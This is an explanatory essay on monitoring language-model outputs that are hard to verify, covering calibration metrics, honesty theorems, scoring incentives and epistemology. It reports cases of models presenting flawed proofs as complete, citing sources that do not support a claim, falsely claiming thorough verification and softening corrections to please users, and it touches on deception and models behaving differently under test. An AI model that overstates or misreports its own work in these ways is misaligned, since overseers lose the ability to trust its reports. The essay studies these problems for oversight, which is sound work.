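# Monitoring hard-to-test reasoning when a model cannot tell its guesses from its knowledge

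## Guesses, knowledge and what a monitor can see

A large language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, choosing each piece by probabilities it learned from earlier text. People use such models for work whose results they cannot easily check, such as proofs of new theorems, medical diagnoses and reviews of other AI systems. The models make mistakes, often called hallucinations when they are false statements of fact, and a mistake usually reads just like a correct answer. Monitoring means deciding which outputs to trust, check or reject. The monitor may be a person, a program or another model. Monitoring is harder when the model cannot distinguish what it has good grounds for from a guess, which is an answer it gives without information that makes the answer reliable.

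A mathematical proof from 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions were not public, and asked experts to referee the results. One problem asked whether an equation with random noise has at most one statistical equilibrium. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro returned a proof presented as complete and unconditional. It correctly showed that an equilibrium exists, but its argument that there is only one relied on a published theorem that it misstated. The theorem guarantees a certain property almost everywhere, while the proof claimed the property everywhere. The output labels this property the "key point". All three referees recommended rejection, and the organisers remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

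A guess can be true. On another problem in the same batch, the system ProofCouncil made a claim about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) and cited two sources for it. One source proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true, but after spending considerable time on it, they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. ProofCouncil had presented a likely claim as an established one, and a referee who checked only whether it was true would have missed this fault.

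The same problem arises with ordinary questions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and made a second version of each with the key name removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In response to the second versions, five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) asked for the missing name or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models were told to be concise and used little or no extended reasoning, so that share could well differ under other conditions.

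### Three ways to be wrong

A wrong statement may come from hidden doubt. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish a model's intrinsic uncertainty, its tendency to give conflicting answers to the same question, from the uncertainty its words express. Hidden doubt is a mismatch between the two. A model asked ten times about the unnamed chief might name four different tribes without expressing doubt about any of them.

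The model may also make a confident error, which is a wrong answer that it gives with high confidence and repeats when asked again. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge will remove them.

A knowing falsehood is different because the model has the right information but states something else. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), defines it as a statement the model believes to be false. The researchers concede that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. Under one of their working tests, a model counts as believing a fact if it could have done well on its training text only by absorbing that fact. A knowing falsehood doesn't require a plan to deceive. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models that could verify a fact when asked still mixed agreement with correction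 when users got it wrong in passing, instead of correcting them plainly. They objected less to a false claim when the user credited it to a textbook rather than a friend.

Monitoring guesses covers hidden doubt and confident error, while knowing falsehoods fall under the study of deception. A monitor still has to tell them apart, because methods for detecting one do not work on the other. Asking a question repeatedly exposes hidden doubt because the answers vary. It does not expose a model that knows the truth and withholds it, since that model can repeat the same falsehood and claim any level of confidence. Methods for catching deception can also miss honest errors. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Joglekar and colleagues in which models learned to confess deliberate safety violations but did not extend this to hallucinations. They interpret this to mean that a model cannot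 report an error that it does not represent internally. A supervisor who relied on confessions would not learn of honest errors and might conclude that there were none.

A wrong answer alone rarely shows whether the model was guessing, sincerely mistaken or deceptive. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counts a mistaken answer as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead, and it counts true statements as deceptive when the model has arranged them to leave a false impression. People tend to assume a motive even without such evidence. After First Proof's first round, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* described models that cite a published result and pretend it is stronger than it is. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that students who make mistakes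 aren't trying to, but "The models are not very honest." He may be right, but the misstated theorem in the equilibrium proof fits all three explanations. The model may have had weak grounds for its version of the theorem and expressed no doubt, under a prompt that told it not to return until it had a complete proof. It may have firmly believed the wrong version. Or it may have had the right version available and written the stronger one because the argument needed it.

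### What makes a claim hard to test

A claim is hard to test when no easy, trusted check can settle it by the time someone must rely on it. Often there is no answer key, as is normal in research. In other cases a check exists but takes too much work. Thirty experts refereed the second First Proof batch, two or three to a proof, while ChatGPT's equilibrium proof had cost about $11 to generate. The first round had no formal grading, and its organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", as the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports. Sometimes the answer comes too late, as when a patient has to choose a treatment now but the ten-year prognosis can't be fully checked for ten years.

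Then there are judges who err systematically. More judges help against random slips and do little against shared ones. The two raters in the study of missing names labelled many replies that merely asked for the missing information as wrong answers, though their own rubric called such replies abstentions. On the replies that both raters scored, they had made this mistake together all 19 times it came up, so their high rate of agreement gave no warning of it. Sadi and colleagues later had to relabel 247 replies. Errors that two checkers, or a model and its checker, tend to make on the same items are correlated errors, and AI checkers may share them too. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports a draft proof in number theory in which twelve rounds of review by leading models found no error. OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent proposes errors and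 another validates them, then found one. (Liu presents OSVerify as one of his own team's systems.)

Checkers also sometimes flag a right answer or a valid step as wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, describe an apparent error that arose because converting the PDF to text had dropped a bar from above a symbol. The error was not in the typeset source.

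How much of this applies depends on the kind of claim. Almost none of it applies to arithmetic, because anyone can redo a multiplication on a calculator. A model that guesses at products therefore does little harm as long as somebody checks them. Formulas are often almost as easy to check. In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) asked a model for a general integration formula. The response included a claim of thorough verification, but the formula was missing necessary factorials. Working out one small case by hand reveals the error.

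A program with tests is somewhat harder to check. The tests run in seconds and don't require trusting the programmer, but they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Guessing is even a reasonable method when a program can give a numerical score for how well each answer meets the goal. Liu describes systems in which a model proposes mathematical constructions and a program scores each one.

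A research proof in ordinary prose is already either right or wrong, but finding out which takes an expert's time. Rewriting it in a formal language such as Lean makes checking it more like checking arithmetic, because Lean's small trusted core checks every step mechanically. Someone must still judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one.

A safety assessment, such as the claim that an AI system will behave in use as it did in testing, can have every difficulty at once: there is no answer key, probing takes a lot of resources, the result is known only later, and the assessors share a blind spot. A single disaster refutes the assessment, but a year without one does not confirm it.

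### What a monitor may see

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for estimating a model's uncertainty into black-box methods, which need only its outputs, and white-box methods, which need access to its internals. Together with outside help, these methods may give a monitor the following to work with.

- The text. Hedges are one clue, and the distribution of detail is another. First Proof's referees repeatedly found routine parts worked out meticulously and the hardest step waved through as "standard arguments".
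- Stated confidence, a number or phrase that the monitor asks for. One version asks the model whether its own answer is true. Ou and colleagues point out that this adds the uncertainty of the judgement to the uncertainty of the answer.
- Repeated samples. The monitor puts the same question several times and looks at how far the answers scatter, sometimes after grouping those that mean the same. A confident error passes this test, because it repeats.
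- Token probabilities, the numbers by which the model chose each piece of text. Access is patchy: the service that Sadi and colleagues used returned these fields empty on every call.
- Internal activations, the intermediate values inside the network, which a probe can read. This requires access to the model itself.
- Outside evidence, such as a source, an experiment, an expert, a second model or proof software. A monitor that works from these and does not rely on the model's own confidence is an outside checker.

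Everything on this list except outside evidence comes from the model being examined. Outside evidence is almost by definition scarce for hard-to-test claims, so the quality of the model's own signals matters a great deal.

### Measuring a signal on 100 answers

A model can attach a confidence to each of its answers. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the confidence is calibrated.

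A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but, as Yona and colleagues note of such a case, its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. A monitor with time to check ten answers can't use that confidence to choose which ten. If the model instead gives 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong, it is badly calibrated, since the answers marked 98% are never right, but anyone who has learned the pattern can sort the answers perfectly. Real models fall somewhere between these two. For example, a model might give 80% on fifty answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% on another fifty, of which 20 are right. That model is calibrated and discriminates a little.

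AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. If every answer gets 60%, every pair ties and AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. If right answers get 99% and wrong ones 98%, the right answer scores higher in every pair and AUROC is 1. In the third pattern, the right answer scores higher in 1,200 pairs, ties in 1,000 and scores lower in 200, so AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71. For comparison, the hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded in their models' answers had an AUROC of 0.56.

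The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Stating 60% for all 100 answers when 60 are right gives (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share right in each bin, weighted by bin size. For the 99/98 pattern, with a bin for each value, that is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.40. The choice of bins changes the result slightly, as one wide bin from 90% to 100% would give 0.39.

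| Stated confidence | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Keeping only the higher-scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | Impossible: all tie |
| 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 60 kept, 0 wrong |
| 80% on fifty (40 right), 40% on fifty (20 right) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0 | 50 kept, 10 wrong |

The constant 60% gives a monitor no information, yet it gets a better Brier score than the pattern that sorts answers perfectly. Ou and colleagues class the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards discrimination. The third pattern scores better than the constant 60%, although the two are equally calibrated.

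The last column of the table is about abstention, which means declining to answer instead of guessing. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. If the model with the third pattern abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, coverage falls to 50% and selective risk falls from 40% to 20%, but the model loses 20 right answers. Whether abstaining improves the score depends on the scoring rule. If only right answers count, a wrong guess loses no points. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect proof in First Proof's third batch could score below zero, while a blank scored zero.

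The same terms apply to a long argument, which also requires distinguishing step confidence, the probability that one step is right, from chain confidence, the probability that every step so far is right. The equilibrium proof could have had high step confidence at nearly every step and still been worthless.

### The missing answer key

Every figure in that table depends on knowing which 60 answers were right. A monitor can use the 99/98 pattern only if somebody has already looked up enough answers to discover that 98% indicates a wrong answer. Experiments on monitoring need questions with known answers, which hard-to-test claims don't have.

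Researchers have ways around this, and each changes what they measure. First Proof chose problems whose contributors already had a proof of at most eight pages, which gave the referees something to compare with but excluded unsolved problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of automatic proof checkers that takes its answer key from First Proof's referee reports. The researchers dropped one system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and then kept only proofs that the referees had unanimously sent back for major revisions or unanimously found essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. The filter makes the answer key trustworthy, but it also removes the proofs on which experts disagreed, where a monitor would most need help.

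The evidence therefore gets harder to check as it gets closer to the cases that worry people. Quiz questions and school mathematics offer thousands of items with reliable answer keys, but they only loosely resemble those cases. Research problems with private solutions come closer, but there are only a few dozen graded attempts, and the grades depend on human judgement. Released work on open questions is what people are worried about, but people find its errors only when they look in the right place, and nobody can count the ones that remain.

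## Theory: what a model's own words can reveal about its reliability

A monitor with no outside evidence can still ask the model how sure it is, but philosophers have long doubted the value of such questions. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared using reason to show that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that asking is useless because the man would claim to be honest whether or not he was.

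### A source that vouches for itself

The modern debate starts with Jonathan Vogel's (2000) attack on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He imagined Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge, although she has no reason to think it reliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, lays out her reasoning. She sees that the gauge reads "F" and trusts it, so she believes the tank is full. From these two beliefs she deduces that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is always right, and so that it is reliable. Every step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified. But she has only checked each reading against a belief she got from that same reading. Vogel called this bootstrapping, and he thought a theory that allows it must be mistaken.

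The problem arises even without the leap from many occasions to "always". In Titelbaum's version, Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she trusts a single reading, she can then deduce that it is always right.

Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. On such theories, people can then learn too easily that it is reliable. A theory could avoid this by requiring them to know that the source is reliable first, but Roxanne would then need a second source to confirm that the gauge is reliable, and a third to confirm the second. James Van Cleve (2003) argued that theories with this requirement lead to wide-ranging scepticism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* treats the question as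 still open.

Supervisors of AI systems already rely on their eyesight and on arithmetic, so without having to defeat scepticism, they only need to decide whether to rely on a model's statements about itself as well. Titelbaum's diagnosis of Roxanne's case helps with that decision. She knew before she started that nothing she would see could count against the gauge. He calls this a no-lose investigation: she has no justification for the claim at the start, knows she will not end up with justification for its opposite, and knows that if the claim is true she will end up with justification for it. His example is a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and convincing false stories if he isn't. The stories the king hears happen to be true, but he learns nothing from them.

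Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes bootstrapping from a more direct procedure. In the direct case, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer wrongly and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it. Asking a model whether it is sure of an answer is close to what Raymond does. Accepting a model's answers for a month and then citing the month as a good record is bootstrapping, as in Roxanne's case, and is easier to do without noticing. Barnett thinks nobody should trust an unverified source on any matter, and that its own reliability is no exception.

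One difference between stated confidence and the jester's stories is that confidence can go down. If a model reports 90% confidence in some answers and 40% in others, the monitor has something that could count against the 40% answers. The reports alone can't show whether those answers are actually worse.

Roxanne can avoid circular reasoning in two ways. She can check today's reading independently by putting a dipstick in the tank. Or she can compare the gauge with the dipstick every day for a month, find that they agree, and then trust the gauge on a day when she has no dipstick. A monitor has no independent check for hard-to-test claims, so it has to rely on a track record from claims that were easier to test.

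### Borrowing a track record from easier cases

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying scientists who had an instrument but no agreed standard for checking it. The physicist Joseph Weber built large aluminium bars meant to vibrate when gravitational waves, faint ripples that general relativity predicts, passed through them. In 1969 he reported about seven signals a day, far more than cosmologists thought possible. Six other detectors found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and his critics found fault with five of them too.

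Collins called the resulting difficulty the experimenter's regress. Such an experiment takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that it was done well is that it gives the right result. People who disagree about the right result therefore have no way to agree on who did the experiment well. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, writes that such an argument "can go on for ever".

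Weber's critics tried to end the argument by calibration. They fed electrostatic pulses into their own bars and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. The critics' detectors were apparently at least as sensitive as his. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar notes on Collins's book *Changing Order*, Collins replied that calibration works only if the substitute signal and the unknown signal affect the instrument in nearly the same way. One researcher doubted that they did, because a pulse at one end of a bar is not much like a wave acting on all of it, so he tried to calibrate with a small rotating bar instead.

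The philosopher Allan Franklin thought Collins had generalised from an unusual case, the gravitational-wave experiment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he maintains that this experiment is not at all typical of physics, and contrasts it with other experiments in how adequate the substitute signal was. According to the abstract of *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, he holds that calibration lets physicists validate a result independently of how they interpret it.

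Franklin is probably right about most of physics, but Collins's worry fits language models better. For these models, the testable questions serve as the substitute signal. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on ten thousand textbook problems, where answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Relying on that figure for an open research question assumes that answers given with 90% confidence are right just as often there. There is reason to doubt this, because the training text includes solutions to textbook problems but not to open ones.

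Physicists later found a better test. Collins describes two "blind injections", in which fake signals were secretly added to the detectors that succeeded Weber's bars, so that the scientists had to analyse them as if they were real. A supervisor can similarly mix problems with known answers into a model's ordinary work, which addresses the risk that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But the planted problems must already have been solved, and the model may still perform differently on unsolved ones.

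### Two theorems about text

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, try to prove that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot verify its honesty. They used software to check their deductions, but acknowledge that the check does not show whether their definitions fit real systems.

The definitions are as follows. A policy π(r | q) is the probability that the model gives response r to query q. The response may be an abstention, written ⊥. A query is "determined" in a possible world if it has a verifiable answer in that world, and "underdetermined" otherwise. A policy is epistemically honest in a world, with margin ε, if it meets two conditions:

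- when the query is determined, the policy gives some correct response with probability at least 1 − ε;
- when the query is underdetermined, the policy abstains with probability at least 1 − ε.

The paper's example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The honest response is to state the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and to abstain in world B, where there is no such researcher.

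*Theorem 1.* If a query is determined in world A and underdetermined in world B, no policy is honest in both worlds for any margin below 0.5.

The policy depends only on the query, so it gives each response the same probability in both worlds. Honesty in A requires a probability of at least 1 − ε for the correct answer, and honesty in B requires at least 1 − ε for abstaining. These are different responses, so their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. The policy therefore can't be honest in both worlds when ε is below 0.5, because the sum would have to be at least 2 − 2ε, which is more than 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, it would have to be at least 1.8.

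A natural response is to let the model look things up, so Mason and Anand define a grounded policy π(r | q, d), where d stands for retrieved documents. Because these documents can differ between the two worlds, such a policy could be honest in both. To examine whether training could produce it, they assume a supervisor with a verification budget B. The supervisor always sees the query and the response, but it sees a verdict only if checking the response takes no more than B.

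*Theorem 2.* If checking a plausible answer about Dr. Yamamoto requires more than B resources in both worlds, then no learning algorithm that optimises the supervisor's reward can converge to a policy that is honest in both.

The supervisor sees the same query and response in A and in B, without a verdict. The reward depends only on what the supervisor sees, so it is the same in both worlds, and Mason and Anand conclude that the expected change to the model's parameters is too. But honesty requires the model to answer in A and abstain in B, and the training signal does not distinguish the two cases. The theorem does not determine which behaviour the model ends up with. A supervisor who rewards abstention whenever checking takes too many resources would get a model that withholds a true answer in A. Mason and Anand remark that supervisors usually prefer a plausible answer to an abstention,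 which favours fabrication.

They also show that if each judge sees only what the previous one passes on, no later judge can have more information than the first. This does not apply to a later judge who goes back to the original output or receives something extra, such as a record of the documents the model retrieved.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 assumes the same model in both worlds, but a real model learns from text that people wrote in only one of them. If Dr. Yamamoto's study exists and other researchers cited it, some of that text probably mentions it. The weights the model learned in training then differ from those it would have learned in world B, which breaks the first step of the proof. The model trained in each world only has to be honest in that world, so no single policy has to be honest in both.

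But the trace has to be strong. With a margin of 0.1, the model trained in A can abstain on the Yamamoto question at most 10% of the time, and the model trained in B must abstain at least 90%. One or two mentions in trillions of words might not produce a difference of 80 percentage points.

Large models seldom err on facts that appear often in their training text, such as Einstein's birthday. They have more trouble with rarer arbitrary facts, because no pattern lets them work out the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on these errors for a base model, which has learned from text but had no further training. Its error rate on arbitrary facts must be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of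 birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

The bound assumes a weak form of calibration, which ordinary training on text tends to produce. A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues note that a database of questions and answers that returned "I don't know" to any other question would never hallucinate. Theorem 1 therefore describes questions about an obscure study fairly well, but questions about a famous study poorly.

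The central assumption, that a policy gives the same probabilities in both worlds, also causes trouble for the remedy that Mason and Anand propose. They want developers to release token entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probabilities spread over possible next words, on the grounds that it is hard to fake through ordinary training. But under this assumption, entropy is also the same in both worlds. Entropy can help only if the weights or the retrieved documents carry some information about which world the model is in, and in that case the text may carry some too. Their experiments fit this reading. Entropy helped, and stated confidence tended to be higher on fabrications, so a monitor who knew this could treat high confidence as a warning sign.

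Theorem 2 has a different gap. Equal rewards do not guarantee equal changes to the model, because the changes also depend on the documents the model had in front of it. The model also learns from other questions, many of which the supervisor can check. If it learns from those to abstain whenever a search finds nothing, it may do the same for Dr. Yamamoto. The theorem does show that rewards on the uncheckable answers cannot teach honesty by themselves. Whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over is an empirical question, the same one Collins raises about the substitute signal. Mason and Anand also make a large concession for a theorem about learning. They limit their claims to supervision after deployment, on the grounds that people preparing training data can spend as long as they like on each example.

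The theorem also covers only answers that take more resources to check than the supervisor has. The claim in the paper's summary is much broader, that no monitor who sees only text can reliably tell honest outputs from plausible fabrications. Suppose a model claims that 8,633 is not a prime number because it equals 89 × 97. Anyone can confirm this from the text alone by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of how the model usually behaves. The factors are a certificate, which is extra text that makes an answer easy to check. A proof in a formal language is a much more powerful certificate. A supervisor can therefore often do better by asking for a certificate than by asking for a confidence level.

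Some certificates verify only part of a claim. A link to Dr. Yamamoto's paper would quickly show that the paper exists, but somebody would still have to read it to check whether the model reported its conclusion correctly. For many claims, including safety assessments, nobody knows how to write a certificate at all, so the condition in Theorem 2 holds almost by definition.

### Why guessing pays

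Mason and Anand remark that supervisors prefer a plausible answer to none. Most tests of models favor guessing in a more exact way, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which students fill in every blank. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that admits when it is unsure.

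"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. The paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests would do little while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. The same argument applies to models with a search tool, because guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search fails.

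Their solution is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose the examiner wants an answer only when the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses some penalty k. A model with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)k.

The examiner wants the expected score for answering to be zero when p = t, so that answering is better than abstaining when p is above t and worse when p is below it. Setting t − (1 − t)k = 0 gives k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) Several school and university entrance exams have used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

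The model from the previous section shows the effect. It gave 80% confidence on 50 answers, of which 40 were right, and 40% confidence on another 50, of which 20 were right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers only the fifty at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −50 |

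With no penalty, the model does best by guessing on everything. With a penalty of 1 or 3, it does best by answering only when it is fairly confident, and with a penalty of 9, it should answer nothing.

Penalising wrong answers requires an examiner who can recognise them, and for hard-to-test claims some will pass as right. Kalai and colleagues note that this already happens on benchmarks where a language model does the grading. Suppose the examiner catches a share c of wrong answers and gives full marks to the rest. The average score for answering becomes 1 − (1 − p)c/(1 − t), so answering scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 1 − (1 − t)/c. If the examiner aims for a threshold of 75% but catches only half the errors, the real threshold falls to 50%. If the examiner catches a quarter of them, it falls to zero, and the model loses nothing by guessing every time. Raising the penalty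 from 3 points to 15 would restore the 75% threshold in that last case, but the examiner would need to know the catch rate to choose that penalty, and would need an answer key to measure it.

The argument shows that the scoring incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models it causes. A better scoring rule can only bring out whatever sense of its own accuracy a model has. If a model is about equally confident in its right and wrong answers, no penalty will teach it which ones to withhold.

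### The price of weak discrimination

Yona and colleagues think that calibration is not enough without discrimination. They simulated the effect of weak discrimination by generating 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and drawing a confidence score for each from one of two overlapping distributions. Right answers tended to score higher. They then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining difficulty came from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71. They had the simulated model abstain when its score fell below a cut-off, and raised the cut-off until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%. At that cut-off, the model also withheld 52% of its right answers.

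Out of 100 questions, the model at first gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Raising the cut-off leaves about 36 right and 5 wrong, and the model abstains on the other 59. The 5% is a share of all the questions, but about 12% of the 41 answers the model still gives are wrong. If a supervisor wanted only 5% of the given answers to be wrong, the model would have to discard roughly 97% of its right answers, given the same two distributions. The 97% depends heavily on the shape of the distributions at the very top, so it would vary a lot between real models, but the two targets would still differ.

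Better discrimination lowers the price. Yona and colleagues put the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and they find that it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Their appendix gives the distributions only for the 0.71 case, so it is worth checking whether the pattern depends on them. If the scores of right and wrong answers instead follow two bell curves of equal width, the share of right answers lost is

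Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.8 is the share of wrong answers to remove (20 of the 25).

| AUROC | Right answers lost, Yona and colleagues | Right answers lost, two bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 27% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 7% |

The two versions agree closely, so the choice of distributions doesn't matter much for this target. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. If that is right, a model that cut its errors this far would lose about a quarter to a half of its correct answers, and they think this explains why developers mostly let their models answer.

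A supervisor could send the 59 withheld answers to an expert instead of discarding them, which would recover the right ones if the expert can check them. But for hard-to-test claims, this uses the expert time that the confidence score was supposed to save.

### Hedging that matches the model's own uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should give its answer and word it with as much confidence as it actually has, rather than choose between answering and abstaining. They call this faithful uncertainty. If a model achieved it, any doubt it had would show in its wording.

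A model's internal confidence in a claim is 1 minus the share of repeated samples that contradict it. Its decisiveness is the probability that a reader, going only by the wording, would give to the claim being true. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between the two over all its claims. Suppose a model names a tribe for the unnamed chief in Sadi and colleagues' question, and four out of ten further samples name a different one. Its internal confidence is 0.6. If it states the answer flatly and readers take it as 95% likely, the faithfulness is 0.65. If it adds a hedge that lowers readers' estimate to 60%, the faithfulness is 1. Because raw scores depend on how often a model is confident, the researchers average over confidence levels. On that scale, 0.5 means that the hedges are unrelated to internal confidence, and current leading models typically score between 0.5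 and 0.7.

This goal is attractive because it requires only that the model's wording match something inside the model, not that the model know what is true. A monitor can also check the match without an answer key, even on an open research question, by asking the same question several times and comparing the hedge with how much the answers vary. The two may not match, so in Titelbaum's terms this is an investigation that the model can lose. The check gets harder with long outputs, because someone has to decide whether two ten-page proofs contradict each other.

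Training a model to hedge faithfully is hard partly because the training examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes as it learns. An example that teaches it to express doubt about a fact may be wrong once the model has learned that fact. A model might also learn a shallow rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, and appear faithful without drawing on its internal state. Yona and colleagues list both as open problems. In response to the objection that users dislike hedging, they suggest that a model can mark one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the rest of the response.

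Keeping hedged answers has a drawback that they discuss only briefly. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence. Abstaining would lose 60 right answers, and stating them all flatly would produce 40 confident errors. Hedging keeps the 60 and warns the reader about the 40, but the reader still can't tell which are which. This works well when the answers are easy to check, but otherwise it leaves the reader with a list of hypotheses and no way to sort them. A perfectly faithful hedge contains the same information as repeated sampling, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

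Faithful hedging does not flag confident errors either. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has an internal confidence of 1, so it is being faithful when it states that answer as plain fact. Yona and colleagues accept this. If ChatGPT would have misstated the key theorem in the equilibrium proof on every attempt, a perfectly faithful version of that proof would have contained no hedge at the wrong step.

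## Theory: how doubt grows along a chain of reasoning

One misstated theorem invalidated the equilibrium proof, regardless of how good its other steps were. Most hard-to-test conclusions come at the end of many-step arguments, so a monitor has to know how doubts about single steps combine. Philosophers debated this question long before language models existed.

### Hume's regress

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), starts from long calculations, where the rules are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. Anyone who finishes a proof should therefore trust it according to how often their reasoning has been right before. Mathematicians grow more confident in a new proof each time they go over it, and more confident still when friends approve and the learned world accepts it. Merchants arrange their accounts so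 that the structure gives more security than the bookkeeper's skill could.

Hume then applies the same argument to the estimate of one's reliability. That estimate is also a fallible judgement, so it needs a correction, and the correction needs another. He thinks each correction must weaken the original belief a little, until an endless series leaves it "reduc'd to nothing". He doesn't expect anyone to lose their beliefs this way, because after the first couple of doubts the mind is strained, further doubts have little influence, and people go on believing by nature.

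Many commentators have read this as a multiplication. If each doubt multiplies confidence by 0.9, say, confidence does sink towards zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, show that the multiplication leaves something out. They imagine Maurice, who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Let B be the claim that he is at least 75% likely to have the right total. He may have the right total even if B is false, perhaps because two slips cancelled out. Suppose the total is 90% likely to be right if B is true and 50% likely if B is false. Then

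P(total right) = 0.9 × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B)).

If Maurice is certain of B, his confidence in the total is 0.9. If he gives B only 0.9, his confidence in the total falls to 0.86. Doubting that estimate in the same way lowers it to 0.844, and an infinite series of doubts lowers it to 5/6, or about 0.833. Each new doubt lowers his confidence by less than the one before. With some other starting numbers, his confidence rises as the doubts accumulate.

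Antonia LoLordo, in *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, thinks such criticisms rely on the wrong idea of probability. On her reading, Hume doesn't treat probabilities as numbers attached to propositions, and he sees reasoning as a train of connected ideas in the mind. She may be right about Hume, but a supervisor who wants to know how often a model's conclusions are true needs numerical probabilities.

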